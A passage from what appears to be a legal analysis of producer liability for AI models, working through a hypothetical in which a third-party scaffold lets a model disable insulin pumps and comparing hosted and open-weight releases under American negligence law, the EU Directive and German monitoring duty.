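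If the law stopped there, a producer could reduce its duties by giving up control. A court can correct this by expecting more precautions before release. Suppose a new scaffold lets a model cause an expected $20,000 of harm a month. The producer of a hosted model notices after one month and needs another to fix the problem, so the expected harm is $40,000. With open weights, attackers might go on for three years, until pump makers have closed the flaws, so the expected harm is 36 × $20,000 = $720,000. A test or safeguard that would have prevented this harm is worth 18 times as much before an open release as before a hosted one.

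An American court can include these later months when it weighs the cost of a precaution against the expected harm. Under the Directive, they also affect what people were entitled to expect in March, since the public may reasonably expect more care with a product that nobody can correct. But the benefits of open weights last just as long, and pump makers can use the same file to find and repair flaws. Being unable to recall a model therefore justifies more thorough testing before release, but it does not make every open release careless.

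### October, November and December

Suppose a stranger publishes a new scaffold on 4 October 2027. On 8 November, a researcher tells the producer that the scaffold lets the producer's model disable insulin pumps, and the attack follows on 13 December. The model's weights have not changed since their release in March, and attackers can use either a hosted or a downloaded copy. The table shows how the producer's position would differ if the injury had happened earlier.

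| Date of injury | Hosted model | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| September, using a private copy of the scaffold | The claim depends on the release and on what monitoring could have shown by then | The claim depends mainly on the release |
| Late October | The development-risk defence is much weaker; fault depends on how soon the producer should have noticed the scaffold | Still mainly the release |
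| 13 December | Strong claim for failing to restrict the model | Claim for failing to warn or stop distribution, if either would have helped |

The October publication matters most for the hosted model. It made the technique accessible while the producer still controlled the model, so the producer can hardly argue under the Directive that nobody could have discovered the danger in that period. Under negligence law, the producer has a reasonable time to notice the technique. Three weeks may be too short to notice an obscure scaffold, but it is long enough to notice one at the top of a public leaderboard.

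By 13 December the producer of the hosted model has known about the capability for five weeks. It could have repeated the researcher's test within days and then blocked such requests or limited long runs. If it did nothing, the wearer has strong claims for negligence in America and under the German monitoring duty, even if the release was blameless. If it acted promptly and the attacker still got through, both claims probably fail. The claim under the Directive may still succeed, because it does not depend on fault.

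With downloaded weights, the outcome depends on what a warning could have achieved. If the pump's maker would have needed ten weeks to design, test and distribute a repair, a warning on 8 November would not have led to one by 13 December. But the maker might have told wearers within days to switch off the pump's wireless connection, which could have prevented the attack.

The date of the attacker's download matters too. If the attacker downloaded the file in April, removing it from the producer's website in November would have changed nothing. If the attacker downloaded it on 20 November, the producer was still distributing a model it knew to be dangerous, and an American court could treat that copy as supplied on that day. The producer might reply that the attacker could have found the file on another website, so the wearer would have to show that removing it from the producer's website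 would have made a difference.
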